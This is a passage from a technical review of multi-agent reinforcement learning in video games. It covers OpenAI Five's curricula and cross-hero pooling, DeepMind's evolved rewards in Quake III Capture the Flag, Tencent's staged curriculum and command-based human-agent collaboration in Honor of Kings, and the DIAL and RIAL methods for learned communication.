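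Adding new actions was riskier than adding new observations. One example is buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game immediately. A script originally decided when to use it. When the team gave the network control of buyback in every game at once, the network did worse than the script. Allies and enemies were all misusing buyback, so the agent adapted its whole strategy to games where this happened, and its skill fell significantly.

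The team solved this by phasing such changes in, slowly raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly. Phasing in protects what the agent already knows, but it can't ensure that the agent learns a new action. Berner and colleagues occasionally saw an agent quickly learn never to use a new action, so it never discovered the few situations where the action helps. Eccles and colleagues often saw much the same with message channels.

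### An accidental curriculum

OpenAI Five started with a simpler game and moved to a harder one. Berner and colleagues say they added features gradually because they were following ordinary engineering practice, in which developers get a simple system working and then add to it, and not "in an effort to build a perfect curriculum".

Self-play gave the agents a curriculum whose stages no one had planned. OpenAI reported that in the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. Within hours they were collecting gold and fighting over the middle lane, and within days they were using basic human strategies. Coordinated attacks by all five heroes came later.

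The designers also used randomness to create easier versions of hard tasks. Roshan is a powerful neutral monster, and the team that kills it gains the Aegis. Early agents were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they would already have learned to avoid it. The designers set Roshan's health at random between zero and its normal value, so even a weak team could sometimes kill it and discover the reward.

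Berner and colleagues report no ablation of this change, but the problem it addresses resembles the one in the signalling game, where an action is rewarded only if another agent is already doing its part. The equivalent change in that game would be to pair the speaker with a competent listener some of the time. That would give the speaker a much stronger gradient, but the designer would be choosing the code.

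The ablation of lane assignments showed that not all of the randomisation mattered. Randomising the heroes' starting strength seems to have been more useful. OpenAI's first one-against-one agent beat other programs but got confused against humans until the team added this randomisation.

Adding more heroes was harder than early tests suggested. In the first week or so of training, an agent learning 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than one learning 17. But when OpenAI tried to expand OpenAI Five's pool to 25, the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks but were not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. OpenAI went back to 17. Developers of agents for Honor of Kings, a similar game, later trained a larger pool with a staged curriculum. The mismatch between OpenAI's early test and its later result is a reason for caution about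 the other small experiments too, since nearly all covered only early training.

### Rerun: training on the final game from the start

The second agent, which OpenAI called Rerun, is the best test of whether the gradual changes were necessary, because it had the final rules, observations and network size throughout. Berner and colleagues give both 12 June and 12 July 2019 as its end date. The July date must be correct, because the run began on 18 May, lasted about two months and included a change of settings on day 42.

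Rerun reached a win rate of over 98% against OpenAI Five using only 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's total. Most of the gradual additions were therefore unnecessary for reaching that level. They may have done some harm, since OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

Rerun still had self-play, randomised games, a rising team spirit and a lengthening horizon, so it does not show that an agent could learn without any curriculum. It did save computation, but it benefited from what the team had learned during the first run, so nobody could have started with it in 2018.

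The exception was Divine Rapier, the item that set Rerun back. OpenAI Five had already trained for about five months when its developers added the item, whereas Rerun had it from the start. The order of the changes apparently mattered here, though Berner and colleagues had seen no reason to think it did. If they are right that low team spirit caused the setback, the item's effect depended on how the team shared its rewards when the item arrived, not on how skilled the agent was by then.

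### What the heroes already knew about each other

OpenAI's June 2018 announcement described no communication channel between the five networks that played as a team. At the time, it was reasonable to expect that they would need at least a report of each other's actions at every step.

This is less surprising given what the networks observe. Dota gives all five players on a team the same view of the map, so the heroes' networks receive nearly identical numbers, including every teammate's position, health, mana, items and abilities. If a teammate has just lost mana and one of its abilities has become temporarily unavailable, it must have used that ability. If a teammate is teleporting, the observations include its destination, which serves as a message about where the teammate is going, with a meaning the game fixes in advance.

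The heroes also share the same network weights, with an extra input identifying the hero each copy of the network controls. In principle, each copy has most of the information needed to predict a teammate's actions, because the teammate runs the same network on almost the same inputs, but there is no direct evidence that it makes such predictions. Each hero's private information is mainly its own memory, its last action, and a few local details such as the nearby terrain.

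In the signalling game, by contrast, only the speaker knows the state. If both players could see it, as the Dota heroes usually can in their game, the message would be useless. OpenAI Five's teamwork is therefore weak evidence about agents that know different things.

OpenAI's description of five unconnected networks was accurate at first but later became outdated. OpenAI's (2018) network diagram for the June version shows no link between players. Its diagram for 6 August (OpenAI, 2018) adds one, which Berner and colleagues later called the "cross-hero pool". In that version, each hero's network condensed its observations into 2,048 numbers before passing them to the LSTM. For each of the first 512, the pool took the largest value among the five heroes and gave it to all of them. If the heroes' values were 0.1, 0.7, 0, 0.3 and 0.2, each would receive 0.7, with no indication of which hero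 it came from. The other 1,536 numbers stayed separate. The final system still pooled 25% of the vector.

The pool was meant to let each hero respond to the few inputs that only its teammates had. This is a form of communication, although the pool comes before the LSTM and so doesn't directly share the heroes' memories or plans. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* that most game systems combine central training with decentralised execution. OpenAI Five fits that description only loosely, because its networks exchanged numbers during play and the final heroes therefore did not choose their actions entirely from their own inputs.

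The pool was probably not essential for teamwork. The June version had already beaten amateur teams without it, and the professional commentator Blitz, who had played against that version, called its teamwork "just overwhelming". Berner and colleagues never tested the heroes' private inputs separately and think they may not have been needed, in which case the pool was not needed either.

Some evidence also comes from games in which humans and OpenAI Five's heroes played on the same side. The agent had trained only with copies of itself, yet it could play with human teammates without extra training, which surprised OpenAI. The heroes therefore could not have relied entirely on having teammates controlled by the same network. But the evidence is mostly testers' comments that they felt supported, which reveal little about how well the mixed teams coordinated.

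Raiman and colleagues report that the humans in those games could also see some of the heroes' plans. The researchers had trained extra networks to read the plans from the LSTM's memory and displayed the results. The heroes themselves had not learned to send this information. This method avoids the problem of agreeing on a code, because people decide in advance what each signal means.

### Was scale the missing ingredient?

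OpenAI had expected Dota to require new algorithms, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which lets an agent choose longer routines as well as single actions. In April 2019 it concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Its best evidence was a comparison of two versions of the same agent. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI Five lost both of its games against top players in August 2018. The version that beat the world champions eight months later used eight times as much computation and won 99.9% of games against the August version.

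Computation was the main difference between the two, but the team had also more than tripled the number of weights and added new observations and items. The August version may also have been at a disadvantage in the newer game. Rerun did better with a fifth of the computation, so total computation alone is a poor guide to skill. Even so, Rerun used more than four times the 35 petaflop/s-days used to train an August 2018 version that beat a team of mostly former professionals.

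OpenAI's claim is convincing if it means that a standard algorithm could master Dota with enough data. The training also used shaped rewards, shared weights and nearly identical observations for all five heroes. Berner and colleagues did not publish a run with five separately trained networks, so their results don't show whether more data would have been enough for such a team, or how much more it would have needed.

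The OpenAI Five team hypothesizes that these methods can solve any continuous, zero-sum environment with two teams, provided computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies in parallel. The signalling game has only one team, but it would become zero-sum if two speaker-listener pairs competed, with each pair's reward equal to its own score minus the other's. It would also take very little compute to simulate. But a speaker can't affect the rival pair's score, so its gradient would be exactly the same as before, and a pair with 70% odds could still get stuck babbling.

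## Capture the Flag: separate learners with evolved rewards

Among large game systems, DeepMind's system for the Capture the Flag mode of the first-person video game Quake III Arena comes closest to a team of separate learners. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents, each with its own neural network. *Science* published a later version of the work in 2019.

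In training games, two teams of two play on a map with a base at each end. To score, a player has to touch the enemy flag, carry it home and touch its own team's flag, which must be at the base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A team can't score while the other side is carrying its flag, so one player often has to recover it while the other waits with the enemy's.

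Each agent sees an 84 by 84 pixel image from its own position, and 15 times a second it picks one of 540 combinations of movements. The map varies from game to game. Teammates have no message channel and can influence each other only through their actions in the game. They often see different things, whereas the Dota heroes' inputs were nearly identical. But the screen shows flag status, so some of what teammates might report is already visible.

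### How separately did the agents learn?

For each training game, the training code picks one agent at random and then draws three others from the population, favouring those of similar skill. If p is the estimated probability that the first agent beats a candidate, the candidate's chance of selection is proportional to

exp(−(p − ½)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

A candidate as skilled as the first agent gets a weight of 1, and one that the first agent would beat 90% of the time gets about 0.06. The code then splits the four agents into teams at random, so an agent's partner in one game may be its opponent in the next.

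Each agent has its own learner, which updates the agent's weights using only that agent's experience. The agents share no gradients or critic, so they are separate learners from one update to the next. But weaker agents sometimes copy the weights of stronger ones, so the separation is not strict.

The copying is part of population-based training, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). The method trains many models at once and adjusts their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) during training, so it finds a schedule for each setting instead of one fixed value. In Capture the Flag, it also adjusted the rewards.

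### Two levels of optimisation

The inner level is ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent changes its policy to maximise

E[Σ γ^t w(ρ_t)]

where ρ_t is the game event at step t and w is the agent's own table of how much each event is worth. The outer level changes w and the hyperparameters to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins. The table covers 13 events:

| Event | Sign of the internal reward | Quake's default points |
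|---|---|---|
| I captured the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captured the flag | + | 5 |
| I tagged an opponent with the flag | + | 2 |
| I tagged an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| I picked up the flag | + | 1 |
| I returned the flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate picked up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returned the flag | + | 0 |
| An opponent tagged me with the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tagged me without the flag | − | 0 |
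| Opponents captured the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents picked up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents returned the flag | − | 0 |

The last column gives the hand-set rewards the researchers used for comparison. For the evolved rewards, they fixed only the signs and drew the starting sizes at random between 0.1 and 10.

The entries for teammates work much like team spirit, except that the amount of sharing can evolve separately for each kind of event. Quake's default points already share captures heavily, but don't share pickups or returns at all. The ratio of 6 to 5 between a player's own capture and a teammate's is what OpenAI's formula would give in a team of two at a team spirit of about 0.91. Neither the default points nor the evolved rewards share tags, because the table has no entry for a teammate's tag.

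From time to time, the training code compares an agent with another from the population. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, to estimate how a team of copies of the first agent would do against a team of copies of the second. If the first agent is too weak, it copies the second's weights, reward table and hyperparameters. Each copied reward and hyperparameter then has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20% (one memory setting follows a different rule), and the agent trains for 1,000 games before it can copy another agent again. If the 13 rewards change independently, about half of all copies keep the reward table unchanged, since 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51.

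The preprint and IEEE Spectrum's report on the *Science* version both give 70% as the threshold for one agent to copy another, but the exact rule is unclear. The preprint describes the threshold as an estimated win probability. Taken literally, this would make two equally good agents copy each other, because each has only a 50% chance. IEEE Spectrum describes it as a ratio, with an agent copying another if its chances of winning are less than 70% as high. Ignoring draws, that means a win probability below about 41%, or a gap of about 31 Elo points between the two agents. The rule could also be that an agent copies any agent that would beat it more than 70% of the time, which takes a gap of about 74 points.

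The outer level also offers some protection against the bicycle problem. These rewards are not potential-based, so an agent could keep earning points for picking up the flag without ever bringing it home. But it would lose games and eventually copy a better agent's rewards. This protection is weaker than Ng and colleagues' theorem because it works only if the population contains an agent with better rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues list the greedy selection and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as limitations.

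Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Defence of the home base became more common towards the end, as one would expect from the larger penalty. Selection produced this schedule of rewards, whereas OpenAI's designers chose the schedule for team spirit by hand.

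In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's summary of the published work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) describe the agents as learning "all from a single reinforcement signal per match". This understates the human input, because people chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. Evolution could only adjust the sizes of the rewards, because it multiplied them by 0.8 or 1.2, which cannot change their signs.

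### What the evolved rewards added

Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, or a little over four years of continuous play. The whole population played for roughly 130 years in total, compared with 45,000 for OpenAI Five.

The researchers compared the full system with simpler ones. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing, and its rating stayed close to a random player's, about 500. A self-play agent rewarded with Quake's default points improved but levelled off below the strong human players, the best fifth of the 40 people tested. The full system passed the average human after about 100,000 games and the strong humans after about 180,000, and finished with a rating of nearly 1,600.

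OpenAI's five-hero agents did learn from wins and losses alone, so this failure is not universal. The discount factor probably explains part of the difference. DeepMind used γ = 0.99 at 15 steps a second, so a reward one minute away counts for about 0.01% of its full value, and nearly all of an agent's actions in a five-minute game got practically no credit for the result. OpenAI lengthened the horizon to an hour for its experiment. DeepMind's agents also had to learn to interpret pixels, while the Dota network received positions and health as numbers. DeepMind's win-or-lose run trained a single network against itself without population-based training, so nothing adjusted its hyperparameters. The researchers did not report results for a population trained on wins and losses alone.

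The comparison between evolved and hand-set rewards also has a weakness. Quake's default scoring gives no points for seven of the 13 events, including all five that carry a penalty in the evolved version. Some of the gain may come from rewarding more events, and a designer free to set the points might have improved on the defaults. The experiment shows that evolved rewards beat the game's own scoring, but not how close a careful human designer could have come.

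### Learning a reward without a tournament

Evolving the rewards required something outside the agents to keep ratings and move weights between them. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) tried a version without this, in which each agent learned its own extra reward from its own observations.

The task was Simple Spread, where three agents must cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Episodes lasted 25 steps, and each method trained for 5,000 episodes with three random seeds. The first method used plain separate learners. The second gave each learner a small network, with 1,617 weights, that produced an additional reward. In the third, the agents had separate policies but shared a critic that received the full state during training. All three methods used the same hand-written bonuses for approaching and covering landmarks.

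| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared critic | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.273 |
| Separate learners | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.960 |
| Separate learners with learned rewards | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.888 |

The learned rewards did not help. The reported reward and coverage are both slightly worse than with plain separate learning, though the difference in reward is not statistically significant. Akella nonetheless writes in places that the learned rewards improved both.

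Akella draws a much broader conclusion, that tasks requiring tight coordination need central training. The results don't support this well. The agents with the shared critic had by far the highest reward but covered the fewest landmarks, in a task that rewards agents for getting close to landmarks and covering them. Akella suggests that they learned complementary positions, but offers only the scores as evidence. At the start of training, the shared-critic agents' returns ranged from about −20 to +19 depending on the seed, so at least one barely trained team scored far above the final average of 1.92. The shared-critic runs also had a higher learning rate and made more passes over each batch. Akella acknowledges the sensitivity to starting weights, and lists the single task, three agents, short episodes and single reward network design as further limits.

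The conclusion also fits poorly with the comparisons Amato reviews, in which shared critics often did no better than separate ones. The study provides little evidence about evolved rewards because it tested a different method. DeepMind's agents kept a reward table only as long as it helped them win, whereas Akella describes updating the reward network jointly with the policy but does not describe a separate check on whether the learned reward improved the team's result.

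### Teamwork without a message channel

Jaderberg and colleagues measured cooperation more directly with a game they called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent had to bring back as many flags as they could on an unfamiliar map. Self-play agents with the default points averaged 9 flags a match, and training in a population raised this to 14. Evolved rewards brought it to 23.

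The largest gain, to 37, came from a better memory. The full agent had two linked LSTMs, one updating at every step and the other every 5 to 20 steps, plus a store of past experience. This suggests the reward was only part of why the agents worked well together. Fetch also measures how well each agent finds its way through a maze, and the researchers did not report scores for a single agent, so it's hard to say how much of any gain came from cooperation.

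In one agent's network, a single neuron also tracked whether the teammate had the flag, firing when it did and staying silent when it didn't. Midway through training, agents often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later mostly stopped. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the change to the agents learning to divide the work in a more complementary way.

The agents could also play with strangers. In a tournament that mixed agents and people at random, without letting the people talk, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the other humans. Varied partners during training may well be the reason, although the researchers did not test this separately with human teammates. (Tests with partners from other training runs, known as cross-play, later became a standard check.)

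Fast reactions explain some of the advantage over humans. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and their tags hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans. DeepMind later trained agents with a 267-millisecond delay in what they saw, and strong human players still won only 21% of games against them.

The most interesting test for communication pitted two professional games testers, who could talk freely, against a pair of agents. On changing maps, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3% after twelve hours of practice. But on one particularly complex fixed map, they were winning consistently after six hours. They studied the routes the agents usually took, drew maps, and talked each other through captures that avoided those routes. According to IEEE Spectrum, this result appeared in a supplementary document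 for the press, not in the *Science* paper.

The agents were no longer learning at that point, so they couldn't change their routes in response. No testers played in silence for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from talking and how much from studying the map. Still, the fixed-map results give some reason to think messages are useful in this game when players have a detailed plan to coordinate. The results on changing maps show that a pair with no messages can usually beat a pair with a full human language if the silent pair has faster reactions and better aim.

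Capture the Flag is therefore good evidence that agents with separate gradients can learn to coordinate through what they see. The agents had no communication channel, so whether they could learn a code remains untested. Adding a channel would probably bring back the difficulties of the two-state game, and drawing partners from a population could make early learning harder. Suppose a listener plays with 29 different speakers, each with a random initial difference of about 0.02 between how often it sends message 1 in the two states. Positive and negative differences partly cancel, so the average is typically only about 0.004. The listener's gradient shrinks in proportion, and detecting it takes roughly 29 times as many games as with one speaker.

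Population-based training might help with one obstacle that Eccles and colleagues identified, the bonus for random behaviour. That bonus was one of the hyperparameters that evolved, so selection could lower it if clearer messages helped agents win. Larger rewards would not help the pair with 70% odds, because its speaker has no gradient to scale up. Copying weights could spread a code through the population once one agent had learned part of it, but the agents that inherited the code would not have learned it separately.

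## Honor of Kings: a staged curriculum and preset messages

Copying skills from one network to another is also central to Tencent's system for *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game. Like Dota 2, it is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), but Li and colleagues describe it as simpler, with a smaller map, fewer abilities per hero and shorter games. Tencent used the game to work on the problem that had made OpenAI go back to 17 heroes.

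### Too many line-ups

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted the possible line-ups, meaning the ways to pick ten heroes and split them into two teams. With 17 heroes there are

C(17,10) × C(10,5) = 19,448 × 252 = 4,900,896

and with 40 heroes there are

C(40,10) × C(10,5) = 847,660,528 × 252 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹

or about 44,000 times as many. A network doesn't need to meet every line-up to play it well, so the count overstates the difficulty. But each hero plays differently, and all ten players in a self-play game keep changing as they learn. If the line-up also changes from game to game, the network has very little that stays constant to learn from. When Ye and colleagues trained 40 heroes on random line-ups, as OpenAI had with its smaller pool, the agent was still far below its target after 20 days.

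### Curriculum self-play in three phases

Their solution, curriculum self-play learning, starts with fixed line-ups. They divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten, and each group into two teams of five. They used records of human games to choose teams that would each win about half the time, since balanced teams work better in self-play. They then trained a separate network on each match-up, with the network playing both sides. These four "teacher" networks had 9 million weights each, about half the final network's 17 million.

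The second phase is distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of others. A single student network played the four fixed match-ups. For each situation it reached, the teacher for that match-up computed its own action probabilities and value estimates. The training code then adjusted the student to reduce

Σ over teachers [ H(π_teacher, π_student) + Σₖ (Vₖ,teacher − Vₖ,student)² ]

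averaged over the student's games. H is the cross-entropy, −Σₐ π_teacher(a) log π_student(a), which is smallest when the student gives every action the same probability as the teacher. The second term copies the teacher's value estimates. The student's own play determines which situations come up, so it also gets corrections after its own mistakes, which recordings of the teachers' games would rarely include. The student improved quickly and levelled off slightly below the teachers.

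In the third phase, the student went back to ordinary reinforcement learning, now with random line-ups from the whole pool. Training moved from one phase to the next once Elo ratings had converged.

The curriculum probably worked because the student could already play every hero competently when the third phase began, and games between random line-ups are easier to learn from when all ten heroes are played competently. It can't have worked by covering the combinations, since the student had met only four of the 2.1 × 10¹¹ line-ups by then.

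Ye and colleagues compared the curriculum with random line-ups from the start, using 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs for each method:

| Heroes | Method | Fixed line-ups | Distillation | Random line-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random from the start | none | none | 192 hours | 192 hours |
| 20 | Curriculum | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 | Random from the start | none | none | over 480 hours | no convergence after 480 hours |
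| 40 | Curriculum | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

The target was the rating of an agent trained on only ten heroes. After 480 hours, the 40-hero agent trained without the curriculum was still 400 Elo points below that target. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about one game in eleven against an agent at the target rating.

With 20 heroes, the curriculum saved only a quarter of the training time, so it helped mainly with the larger pool. The last phase took only six times as long for 40 heroes as for 20, even though there were about 4,600 times as many possible line-ups. That is a good sign for larger pools, and Tencent's later experiments used more than 100 heroes.

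In an ablation on the 40-hero system, the curriculum also improved the final rating at equal training time. But the curriculum combines smaller networks, fixed line-ups and distillation. The ablation removed all three together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the order of the tasks. Some of the gain may have come from doing the early learning in a smaller, faster network.

### Five value estimates and a better-informed critic

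The rewards in Honor of Kings resemble OpenAI's. A hero earns 0.005 points per unit of gold and 2.5 for destroying the enemy base, so a win is worth as much as 500 gold. The hero also gains a point for each kill and loses one for each death. The published list has no equivalent of team spirit, but it includes a reward for assisting with a teammate's kill.

The critic handles these rewards differently from OpenAI Five's. Ye and colleagues sorted them into five groups and gave the critic a separate output, or "head", for each:

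- farming, which covers gold, experience, mana and attacks on neutral monsters
- kills, deaths and assists, plus related events such as last hits
- damage, which covers the hero's own health and harm to enemy heroes
- pushing, which covers attacks on turrets and the enemy base
- winning or losing

Each head learns to predict the future reward from its own group, and the total estimate is a weighted sum:

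V = Σₖ wₖVₖ

Suppose a hero leaves its lane to join an attack on a turret. Its expected farming reward falls and its expected pushing reward rises. If the attack fails, the error appears in the pushing head, and the farming head can stay as it was. A critic with one output would give only an error in the total. The grouping separates rewards by kind of event but does not identify which teammate caused the event.

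During training, the critic also received 560 numbers that the policy did not, including the positions of enemy heroes hidden from the team. If a hidden enemy kills a hero, a critic with this information can predict the loss, so training penalizes the hero's last move less. In ablations, the five heads and the hidden information both raised the agent's rating above that of a version with a value estimate like OpenAI Five's.

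A better critic would not help the two-state pair with 70% odds, because the gradient is zero and the critic would only remove the noise around it.

The third training improvement concerned old data. PPO's limit on each update doesn't apply when an action turned out badly and the current policy is much more likely to choose it than the policy that collected the data, so the penalty can be very large. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) had added a second limit for this case in one-against-one games. The five-hero system set this limit to 3, so an action that is now 50 times as likely and scored 1 point below expectation contributes −3 to the objective instead of −50. This change also raised the rating in the ablations.

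### Results against people

Between February and April 2020, the 40-hero system won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams. In May, Tencent opened it to top-ranked players for five days, and it won 97.7% of 642,047 matches. The agent averaged about as many actions per minute as top players (80.5 against 80.3), and its response time was 193 milliseconds.

Some of these wins may have come from choosing heroes well. A separate program searched through possible picks before each match, using a network that predicted which line-up would win. In tests against a program that picked the heroes with the highest win rates, it won 68% of matches.

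As with OpenAI Five, one network with shared weights controlled every hero. The four teachers learned independently, but each controlled all ten heroes in its own match-up, so no hero had to cooperate with a teammate that was learning separately.

### Turning signals into commands

The agents were less useful as teammates for people. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, point out that the agents' strategies differed from human ones and that people could not discuss plans with them. The researchers built on the signal system in Honor of Kings, which lets human players drag a signal button onto a spot on the small map so that the signal appears on their teammates' maps.

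A hand-written converter turns each signal into a "meta-command" made up of a location, an event and a time limit. The location is one of 144 squares on the map, and the event is one of the game's 103 units, such as a monster to attack. The time limit is always 20 seconds, because strong human players complete about 80% of such plans in that time. For example, "Come and kill the dragon" becomes the dragon's square, the dragon and 20 seconds. The same converter works in reverse, so people see the agents' commands as ordinary signals.

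Training had three stages, and the first taught a network to produce commands. Gao and colleagues took recordings of games by the top 1% of players and, for each moment, looked up where a hero was and what it was doing 20 seconds later. They treated this as the command the player had been following. The labels therefore came from what players did, not from signals they sent, so an agent's message is a forecast of what a strong human in its position would do next. The researchers nevertheless describe the network as learning the commands that humans send.

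The second stage taught the agents to carry out commands. The researchers started from WuKong, the agent of the 2020 work, and added an intrinsic reward, meaning one that comes from the training code and not from events in the game. If d is the hero's distance from the commanded location, the reward at each step is

dₜ − dₜ₊₁

This is the reward from the undiscounted bicycle example. Over a whole command, it adds up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not apply, because the final potential depends on where the hero ends up. Here the designers wanted to change the best policy so that agents would follow commands.

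With a high enough weight on this reward, agents completed nearly 100% of commands, but they won far fewer games because some commands were bad and got them killed. The researchers compromised on a weight of 16, at which agents completed 82% of commands and still won about half their games against the original agent.

The event has no reward of its own because writing one for every possible event would have been impractical. When an agent accepts a human's command, the system discards the event and the agent follows its policy at that location. A player who signals an attack on the dragon is therefore only telling the agent to go to the dragon. The agent uses only the location in the message, which is one of 144 squares, or about 7.2 bits of information.

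### Choosing which command to follow

Several teammates may send commands at once, so the third stage trained a selector that estimates the value of each one, including the agent's own. It learned by self-play, with agents sending commands to each other. The reward for choosing a command was

(game rewards before arrival) + 2 × (game rewards from arrival to the end of the 20 seconds)

The doubling reflects the idea that going to the dragon is pointless unless the team can then kill it. The selector also uses grouped value heads like those in the 2020 system.

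Gao and colleagues tested four kinds of agent team against WuKong, with 600 matches each:

| How agents chose a command | Win rate against WuKong |
|---|---|
| Always followed their own | 49.2% |
| Picked one at random | 18.5% |
| Picked the nearest | 39.5% |
| Used the learned selector | 57.8% |

Following messages indiscriminately was much worse than having none, even though every message had a clear meaning. With the selector, messages gave agents an advantage of about nine percentage points over agents that followed only their own commands.

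It's less clear that this advantage came from communication. Gao and colleagues mention that teammates' observations are shared, so the messages conveyed plans more than facts that only the sender knew. The selector also let each agent compare several good destinations, while the agents without messages had to accept the first one their network produced. Some of the gain could therefore have come from better planning by each agent. A useful control would have been an agent that generated several commands of its own and chose among them with the same kind of selector.

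The human tests are more convincing on this point because a person has no network that the agents could run to predict that person's plans. Thirty experienced players took part, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. They played alongside agents against a fixed team of five agents that did not communicate. The researchers blocked messages between the players' agent teammates, leaving only messages to and from people.

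| Team | No messages | Random choice | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top-1% player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

The selector raised the win rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in every kind of team. Agents followed 73% of the top players' commands, and those players followed 78.5% of the agents' commands, close to the 75% rate at which top players followed each other's. Participants rated agents that obeyed at random as slightly more responsive than agents that ignored commands, but gave them a much lower overall score, about 1.3 out of 5 against 2.6. Agents with the selector scored about 4.4 overall.

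### Sharing a human teammate's reward

The same group later tried to make agents more helpful by changing their rewards, and ran into a problem that team spirit can also cause. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked players what they wanted from a game besides winning, and rewarded agents when a teammate achieved those goals. In simulations with a model of a human player, agents that directly received this reward followed their teammate around for the whole game, and their win rate fell sharply. They were getting credit for things the teammate would have done anyway.

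The researchers fixed most of this by estimating how well the teammate would do alongside the original agent and rewarding only improvements on that estimate. In tests with real players, the change raised the average number of highlights per game from 0.53 to 0.87 for top players and from 0.37 to 0.75 for the others. Win rates fell slightly, from 52% to 46.7% and from 34% to 30%, but participants still preferred the new agents. A speaker that shares its listener's reward faces the same difficulty, because it also gets credit when the listener succeeds without using the message.

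### Learned play, supplied meanings

The curriculum taught the Honor of Kings agents how to play, but people decided what the messages meant. The designers fixed the list of locations, human recordings determined which command an agent would send in each situation, and the distance reward taught agents to respond. After these steps, the selector learned when a message was worth following. This would be like giving the listener in the two-state game a speaker that already uses a fixed code. The listener would have something to learn from the first game onward, and could also learn to ignore the speaker when that earned more reward.

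Tencent's more recent work makes the messages richer in the same way. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets people speak commands such as "clear the second floor" to an AI teammate in a shooting game. Language models translate the speech into actions and targets that the designers have defined, so people still supply both the language and its connection to the game. The system handled 87.2% of commands correctly.

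Other researchers have used curricula while agents learned their own messages, but if Tencent's teachers did so, two that trained apart could learn opposite codes. The student could tell the two teachers' games apart by their heroes and keep both codes. But once random line-ups mixed heroes from the two groups, a speaker using one code could be paired with a listener using the other. If the student couldn't tell the games apart and copied both teachers equally, it would babble, sending message 1 half the time in either state.

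## DIAL and IC3Net: gradients passed between agents

In Honor of Kings, people decided what the messages meant. Other work lets the agents decide, but connects their networks during training so that a listener's errors directly change the speaker. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared this method with ordinary trial and error.

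### Two ways to train a speaker

Both of their methods use Q-learning. The network predicts how much future reward each action will bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions.

The first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as another action. The network predicts a value for each message, and the speaker learns that value only from the reward that follows. Foerster and colleagues had to turn off the usual replay of old experience because that experience reflected how teammates behaved earlier in training.

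The second method is differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). During training the speaker outputs a real number m, and the listener receives

logistic(m + noise)

which always lies between 0 and 1. The training code can calculate how a small change in m would have changed the listener's prediction error, and it adjusts the speaker's weights accordingly. After training, the speaker sends 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise, so the agents really do exchange single bits.

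The noise prepares the speaker for that switch. It usually has a standard deviation of 2, so when m is near 0, the listener can receive almost any value. At m = 6, the listener receives at least 0.88 about 98% of the time. The speaker therefore learns to use large positive and large negative values, which remain distinguishable after rounding. Foerster and colleagues found that training needed this noise to succeed.

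### What the gradient adds in the two-state game

Suppose the speaker in the two-state game can send any number x between 0 and 1, and the listener guesses A with probability q0 + x(q1 − q0). If the two states are equally likely, the expected gradient for the speaker's message in state A is still ½(q1 − q0). The continuous message changes only how easily the training code can measure this gradient.

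When q1 − q0 = 0.02, a speaker learning from reward alone needs about 5,000 games to reduce the noise to the size of this gradient. If the training code can read the slope from the listener's network, it gets 0.02 whenever the state is A, so one such game is enough.

DIAL trains the speaker using the listener's prediction error, not the reward itself. Suppose the state is A and the listener expects either guess to earn 0.5, but a higher message x would make it expect slightly more from guessing A and slightly less from guessing B. If it guesses A, it earns 1, so its prediction was too low and a higher x would have improved it. If it guesses B, it earns 0, so its prediction was too high and a higher x would have improved it too. In both cases, the speaker learns to raise x. With RIAL, the same message would look good after the first game and bad after the second.

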